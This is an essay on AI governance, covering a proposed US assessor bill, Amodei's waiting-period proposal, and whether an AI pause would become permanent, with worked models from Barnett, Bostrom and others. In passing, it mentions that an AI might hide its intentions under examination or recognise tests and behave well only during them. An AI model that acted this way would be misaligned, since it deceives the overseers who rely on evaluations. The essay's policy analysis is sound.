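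Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when disaster is close. The bill would also exempt the assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the assessors had become too lenient. A company would need a licensed assessor only if it exceeded both financial limits, so a start-up with a very capable model and little revenue would not need one.

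Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the start of December, *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reported that the autumn's calls for oversight had produced no new laws.

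The bill came from a wider draft that would stop states from regulating how companies build models. That restriction would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date is safer here than it was for the chemical plant programme, because if Congress does nothing, a restriction on state safety laws lapses and no federal protection disappears.

### Amodei's speed limit

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that transparency laws, controls on chip exports and data on AI's economic effects were not enough, although safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on them. He proposed testing models before release, much as regulators test aircraft. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow improvements in AI so that safety work could keep up.

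The November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the companies, a waiting period, and safety thresholds that a company has to meet before it may go further. The government could block a model's release or even its training. Those decisions would rely on the kind of judgement that Anthropic found so difficult in February. If Anthropic's own specialists could not tell whether Claude had passed a threshold, an agency will struggle too, and its decisions will be open to challenge in court. Lifland accepts that disputes are unavoidable but would still rather have the government decide than leave companies to weigh their own risks and benefits.

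The waiting period needs less judgement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. As an invented example, suppose a team needs 120 days to build a new model, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. During a waiting period, the team keeps using the best model it is allowed to use.

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
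|---|---|---|---|
| First model ready | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Second model ready | Day 180 | Day 187 | Day 218 |
| Third model ready | Day 210 | Day 224 | Day 278 |
| Fourth model ready | Day 225 | Day 246 | Day 315 |

The 75-day wait delays the second model by 38 days and the fourth by 90. A fixed wait thus has more effect as AI speeds up research, even if no one revises the rule. It still doesn't stop the acceleration, since the gap between successive models keeps shrinking.

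Lifland's much more detailed model gives a similar pattern. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement.

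That assumption is generous, because the proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If "significantly" means 25 percent better than the previous model, a company that improves its models by 20 percent at a time never has to wait, even though four such steps double their capability. Boeing likewise kept the 737 under its original type certificate through many modifications. A better rule would compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, so the second 20 percent step would trigger a new wait.

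Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially without new legislation. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Both features make it easier to tighten the rules. The outline does not specify who could shorten the wait, what evidence would justify doing so, or when anyone would have to review it. Officials who fear blame for an accident would have little reason to shorten it, so the wait could lead to precautionary stagnation. Amodei calls the proposal an early outline, and it would be easy to add a review date and require the same standard of evidence for lengthening the wait as for shortening it.

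### The fear of a queue

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, compares Amodei's plans to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes his argument from August that models would wait in line for their tests, as new products wait years for the FAA and the FDA, and that China would win. In response to the November essay, he added that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation but the makers of small custom models can't.

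Sacks has a point about delay, as the long wait for better headlamps shows. But approval times can be shortened. Better management sped up reactor reviews, and deadlines sped up drug reviews, though possibly with some loss of safety.

The objection also applies more to some of Amodei's proposals than to others. Compulsory testing could create a queue if there were too few testers. The waiting period ends automatically unless the agency extends it, so, unlike under an approval system, nobody is delayed when the agency falls behind.

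The claim that the rules would protect incumbents is easier to check against their details than against Amodei's motives. An established company that wanted protection from newcomers would probably also want a ban on stricter state laws and a shield against lawsuits. Amodei opposes a broad ban of that kind and any weakening of liability. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI's lobbyists partly support, spares start-ups the most expensive requirement, which weakens the objection about start-ups. It doesn't answer Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that the big companies would end up writing the rules, and that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down.

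China is a harder problem for Amodei, because a national law can keep a cautious company from falling behind its American rivals but not its Chinese ones. Amodei believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

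Sacks would instead leave safety to the developers, CBS News reported in September in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. That would avoid queues and fixed costs, but it would leave the rules to companies whose promises already depend on what their rivals do.

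## Whether a pause on AI would become permanent

Amodei wants to slow AI down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams reports. Others want governments to halt the most advanced work until it can continue safely. One objection is that the halt might never end, because voters would blame officials for a disaster after they lifted it, but not for cures that never arrived. A permanent halt would be precautionary stagnation on an enormous scale. But a pause with no end date may still be possible to end.

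### How a short pause could turn into a long one

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made the best-known version of this argument in 2023. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would legally restrict advanced AI in a way that delayed its spread by more than ten years and had no fixed, predictable end date. By advanced AI he meant systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. A ban that ended after 15 years could count, so his estimate is not the probability of a permanent pause. It also includes bans that were open-ended from the start, so it doesn't show how often short pauses become long ones.

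Barnett described three routes to such an outcome. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, extend a pause that they had meant to be temporary, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build advanced AI even though it remained legal. His case for expecting an extension can be set out as follows:

1. Governments will lift a pause only when somebody proves that advanced AI is safe.
2. Nobody can strictly prove this, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination.
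3. The longer the pause lasts, the larger the jump in capability when it ends, so lifting it looks more dangerous every year.
4. People with other reasons to keep the ban, such as protecting jobs, will defend it too.
5. Therefore governments will extend the pause by default.

Barnett is probably right about strict proof, and some people who think Amodei's plan is too weak agree with him. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose.

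But regulators seldom demand strict proof of safety. They could decide how much risk is acceptable and ask for evidence that a system stays below it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80 percent risk would pass three such tests in a row less than 1 percent of the time. One with a 20 percent risk would pass all three 51 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent risk 73 percent. Three tests would therefore usually catch the most dangerous of these systems but do little to distinguish the other two. It would take 32 tests before an unbroken run of passes was 20 times as likely from a system with a 1 percent risk as from one with a 10 percent risk. How long a pause lasts therefore depends heavily on how much risk a government will tolerate. A dangerous system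 could also pass every test by recognising the tests and behaving well during them.

The jump in capability is easier to quantify. Barnett cited estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. The table shows how much more capability, measured in equivalent computing, a fixed budget would buy at the end of the pause if hardware prices halved every two and a half years.

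| Length of pause | Only hardware improves | Hardware and algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 11 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | About 400 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | About 165,000 times |

The last column is probably far too high for a real pause. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* predicts that algorithms would improve much more slowly once money and talent moved to other industries. A government could also lift the pause in stages. Tripling the permitted computing every six months would clear even a 400-fold backlog in about three years, which is faster than the very slow exit that Barnett thought would have much the same effect as an indefinite ban.

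Cheaper computing also makes a pause harder to maintain. In the most extreme case in the table, a training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost about $600 ten years later. Barnett therefore doubted that a pause could last more than a few decades without something like a global police state. This gives some reason to doubt that a pause would become permanent, since the same progress that makes officials afraid to lift the ban also makes it easier for others to break.

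### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that lasted

Barnett supported his forecast with earlier moratoria, some that governments or scientists soon lifted and some that became lasting bans.

| Restriction | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists replaced it with precautions after seven months |
| Consumer genetic health tests, 2013 | The FDA began to authorise individual tests in 2015 |
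| Research that makes viruses more dangerous, 2014 | The US government resumed funding in 2017, with extra review |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
| Human cloning and inheritable gene editing | Bans mostly remain, though Britain legalised a technique that replaces faulty mitochondria in 2015 |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | A three-month moratorium led to a complete phase-out |

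The nuclear test moratorium did not turn into a permanent ban. It collapsed after less than three years, and the largest bomb ever tested exploded in October 1961. The treaty that followed was a separate, narrower agreement that allowed underground tests, which the nuclear powers used to keep improving their weapons. A pause can also return after it is lifted, as happened with the virus research. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials wrote a new policy.

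Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium looks like the clearest case of a temporary measure that became permanent, but it is weak evidence that a pause on AI would do the same. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government took the country's oldest reactors offline for three months. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. But Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Merkel's government had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium therefore returned the country to an older policy that had many supporters, whereas most supporters of a pause on AI want to lift it one day.

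Commercial whaling is a better example for Barnett's side. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce commercial catch limits to zero and promised to reassess the decision by 1990. Its scientists worked out a cautious way to calculate sustainable catches, which the commission accepted in 1994. Neither the scheduled review nor the new method ended the ban, because lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes and many governments had come to oppose whaling altogether. But even this ban is incomplete, since Norway hunts under a formal objection and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

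If cloning and gene editing count separately, Barnett had seven cases, four of which lasted by his classification. Even in a random sample, four out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 18 and 90 percent. His sample isn't random, because people remember famous bans better than pauses that ended quietly. The precedents show that some pauses last and others end, but we can't use them to estimate the probability that a pause on AI would become permanent.

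### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without it. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

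Waiting can be better than either option, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Let p be the initial risk and r the continuous rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these results:

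| Initial risk | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 0.6 years |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, even a 50 percent risk would not justify waiting if research lowered the risk by only 1 percent a year, because ordinary deaths during the delay would outweigh the added safety.

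Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build a sufficiently capable system, when researchers can examine it directly and use it in their work. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

He also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Companies could spend their effort on paperwork that doesn't improve safety. Enforcement could require a powerful control apparatus. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Only the last of the fourteen is that a brief moratorium turns into a lasting ban. Supporters of a pause have objected that many of the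 others describe failed pauses, and so are reasons to design a pause well rather than to go without one. The objection is fair, but a decision about any policy has to take into account its chance of failing.

Bostrom suggests a psychological mechanism for endless delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give full weight to what happens this year and half weight to everything later. Launching causes 10 units of danger and disruption in the first year and brings 16 units of benefit afterwards. A launch planned for next year looks worth 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 10 = 3. When next year arrives, the same launch looks worth 0.5 × 16 − 10 = −2, so people put it off for another year, and they can repeat this forever.

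Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent a pause from becoming permanent, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion. A leading company can use its lead to pause only until a rival catches up. A national moratorium can last longer. A tightly enforced global ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because the enforcement that stops rivals from undermining it also keeps development from continuing anywhere else.

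Bostrom warns that his models do not justify any particular policy by themselves. The models cover only people already alive, and most of the benefit comes from assuming that superintelligence would extend their lives enormously.

### Muddling along without advanced AI

Some opponents of a long pause think the world would do badly without advanced AI. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent. He thought it more than 50 percent likely that, without AI, people would be dead or heading for social collapse within a century.

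An AI Impacts essay disagrees, arguing that a technology can stall for decades without wrecking society. No new American nuclear plant was both started and finished between 1978 and 2023. Someone who learned this in 1978 might have predicted a war or a dictatorship, but the rest of the economy kept growing. Society has also been fine despite strong resistance to geoengineering research and to trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The essay argues that innovation depends on a few hard-to-replace clusters of people and companies, so research that regulators stop in one place often doesn't reappear elsewhere. It also argues that inventions are easier to prevent than to contain once they exist, and that AI can be restricted through its chips because very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

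These examples have the same selection problem as Barnett's, because the essay looks for technologies that people managed to resist. Biological weapons are also a discouraging example, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against them and went on developing them. AI may be harder to control than reactors, since people can do the research remotely and copy the result in seconds. Slow demand and construction costs explain much of the American nuclear decline, so the decline shows less about regulation than AI Impacts and Barnett suppose.

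The essay is more persuasive about the downsides of a pause than about its length. If a pause could last 50 years without a police state, Barnett is wrong about what a long pause would require, but his forecast that one might happen becomes more plausible. AI Impacts notes that most of its evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years and that much less concerns pauses of 1,000 years.

Other supporters reply that a realistic global pause would have no fixed length and would end when enough people agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. This is reasonable, but whaling shows that persuading a majority may not be enough if the rules require more than a majority.

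A pause could also end too soon. The nuclear powers abandoned their test moratorium within three years, even though each could detect the others' large explosions. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for at least six months, and none of the leading companies did. As long as several companies and countries are competing closely, an early collapse seems a more immediate danger than a permanent pause.

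### What would end the pauses now on offer

Current proposals differ greatly in their exit conditions. They include the public statement of October 2025, quoted in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Sanders had earlier proposed to stop only the building of data centres, in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

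| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Draft treaty | Development of superintelligence anywhere | Adequate safeguards, possibly after decades |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence | Nothing, short of a new law |
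| Sanders–Casar pause | Development of other advanced AI | A fully staffed department with safety rules in place |
| Data centre bill | New data centres | A law that protects the public from AI's dangers |

The statement rightly bases its conditions on the hazard, but it doesn't specify who would decide when they are met. If "broad consensus" required agreement from 90 percent of experts and 12 percent could never be persuaded, the prohibition would be permanent. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement a global ban and "not a call for a temporary pause", although its wording plainly allows the prohibition to end.

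The draft treaty forbids its parties to develop superintelligence and requires them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop others. This goes further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the drafters think that even one escape from control would be too many. The older treaty is also a useful precedent for duration, since it originally ran for 25 years and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. Barnett's argument predicts such extensions, but this one wasn't stagnation, because nuclear weapons were still dangerous.

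The Sanders–Casar pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause. This restriction might block some of the safety research that Bostrom considers most valuable, since researchers often have to modify a model to study or correct it.

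The condition for ending the pause is a larger problem. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* also reports that the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Neither event is evidence about how dangerous AI is. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who favoured it could end the pause with a hasty set of weak rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an established agency under direct orders to hurry, missed the deadline for most of its major rules. A new department would probably take longer to write its rules.

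The Sanders-Casar bill would ban artificial superintelligence permanently, with no exit condition. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The ban's scope also depends on how superintelligence is defined. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced bill covers systems that surpass human abilities in most fields, as well as any system able to destroy or disempower humanity. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress, so its drafters have time to add an exit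 condition.

### When a permanent pause would be a catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction. Under permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. People might live fairly well, but they would lose nearly everything that a much larger and more capable civilisation could have achieved.

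On this view, a long delay does little harm unless it becomes permanent, in which case almost everything is lost. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years, because the resources of the universe will last for billions. In his 2026 paper, he recommends much shorter waits, mainly because he counts only people alive now, who die at a rate of about 2.5 percent a year. If instead only the survival of civilisation matters, and other dangers pose a 0.1 percent risk to it each year, the best wait is about 29 years when AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The corresponding wait in the table above is less than one year.

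The chance that a pause never ends then becomes crucial. Let p₀ be the risk of an AI catastrophe without a pause, p₁ the risk after one, and q the chance that the pause is permanent. If permanent stagnation is worth nothing, a pause improves the odds of a good future when

(1 − q)(1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀, which means q < (p₀ − p₁)/(1 − p₁).

If a stagnant future is worth a share v of a fully developed one, the denominator becomes 1 − p₁ − v.

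| AI risk without a pause | AI risk after a pause | Highest acceptable q if stagnation is worthless | Highest acceptable q if it is worth half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 37.5% | 100% |

The right figure for q is the chance that no later generation ever lifts the ban. It must be much smaller than Barnett's estimate of 10 to 50 percent, which covers restrictions that end after a decade or two. The value of v is even more uncertain. AI Impacts expects lives to keep improving without AI, which supports a higher v for people who care mainly about the coming centuries. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live would choose a value near zero. Barnett also doubts that human values would stay intact through a very long delay, so he would count a ban lasting thousands of years as a serious loss even if it ended.

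### Whether AI could make a ban last forever

Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of keeping a ban, the ban would have a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations and a 13 percent chance of surviving forty, or about 1,000 years. AI Impacts similarly thinks that an institution, even a police state, can last that long only if it persuades each new generation of its worth.

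In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially any intellectual work people can, could remove this source of change. An institution could store its goals digitally, run many copies of the AI systems that carry them out, and compare the copies to detect drift. If it could also defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

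Error correction explains why the period could be so long. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, failures are independent, and the majority repairs the rest every year. With three copies, most would be corrupted in the same year about once in 3,400 years, and with nine, about once in 80 million years. Real failures would often be related, because every copy could share a hidden flaw or fall to the same attack. The calculation shows that stored goals need not decay, but it doesn't establish that an institution could survive every enemy.

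The argument also assumes that people can build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given. If they could, much of the safety case for a pause would disappear, though a government might keep the ban to protect its own power. A pause that starts before AGI exists would have to rely mostly on human officials, helped by weaker AI, so it would probably remain reversible. The danger of permanence is greater if one body controls AGI and forbids everyone else to develop it. That could happen during the late pause that Bostrom prefers, because the systems that help researchers with safety could also help a government enforce the ban. A late pause therefore needs firm limits on who controls the finished system and on how long the pause lasts.

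### Whether slower growth lowers the total risk

Waiting is not safe if other technologies could destroy civilisation in the meantime. Leopold Aschenbrenner examined this problem in a 2020 paper. As Bostrom summarises it, humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which people can already create technologies that might wipe them out but are still too poor to spend much on protection. Faster growth can shorten that period and improve long-run survival, even if it raises the risk at first.

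Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell developed the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Part of it follows from simple arithmetic. Let δ(A) be the yearly risk at technology level A, and let g be the speed at which A rises. Society spends dA/g years crossing each small step, so the total hazard is

H = ∫ δ(A)/g dA,

and the chance of survival is e^(−H). Doubling the speed halves H. If technology stops for good at a level where the yearly risk is constant and above zero, H grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

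The other part concerns policy. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. Under fairly broad conditions, the yearly risk first rises and then falls as technology advances, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

This result assumes that most of the danger comes from having a technology rather than from developing it, which may not be true of AI. Slowing down doesn't change the total risk from development if each new step carries a fixed risk, but it reduces that total if haste makes each step riskier. A simple formula that combines the hazards of existing technologies and of haste, again with invented numbers, is H = 0.05/s + 0.2s, where s is the speed of development compared with today's. The first term is the hazard from existing technologies, and the second is the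 hazard from haste.

| Speed compared with today | Total hazard H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 0.425 | 35% |
| The same | 0.25 | 22% |
| Half | 0.2 | 18% |
| One-tenth | 0.52 | 41% |

Half speed is best in this example, but one-tenth speed is worse than double speed. If haste were more dangerous, the best speed would be lower, but it would never be zero as long as other dangers persist. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if it adds enough danger directly or if policy fails badly enough. Competing AI companies are very different from the sensible government in their model.

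A pause on AI would also slow some technologies more than others. Work on vaccines, pathogen detection and clean energy could continue, although without help from more advanced AI. A narrow pause could reduce the risk from haste while other safeguards improved. The formula can't represent this because it uses a single speed for all technology. A narrow pause could also delay the AI system that would have made those safeguards work.
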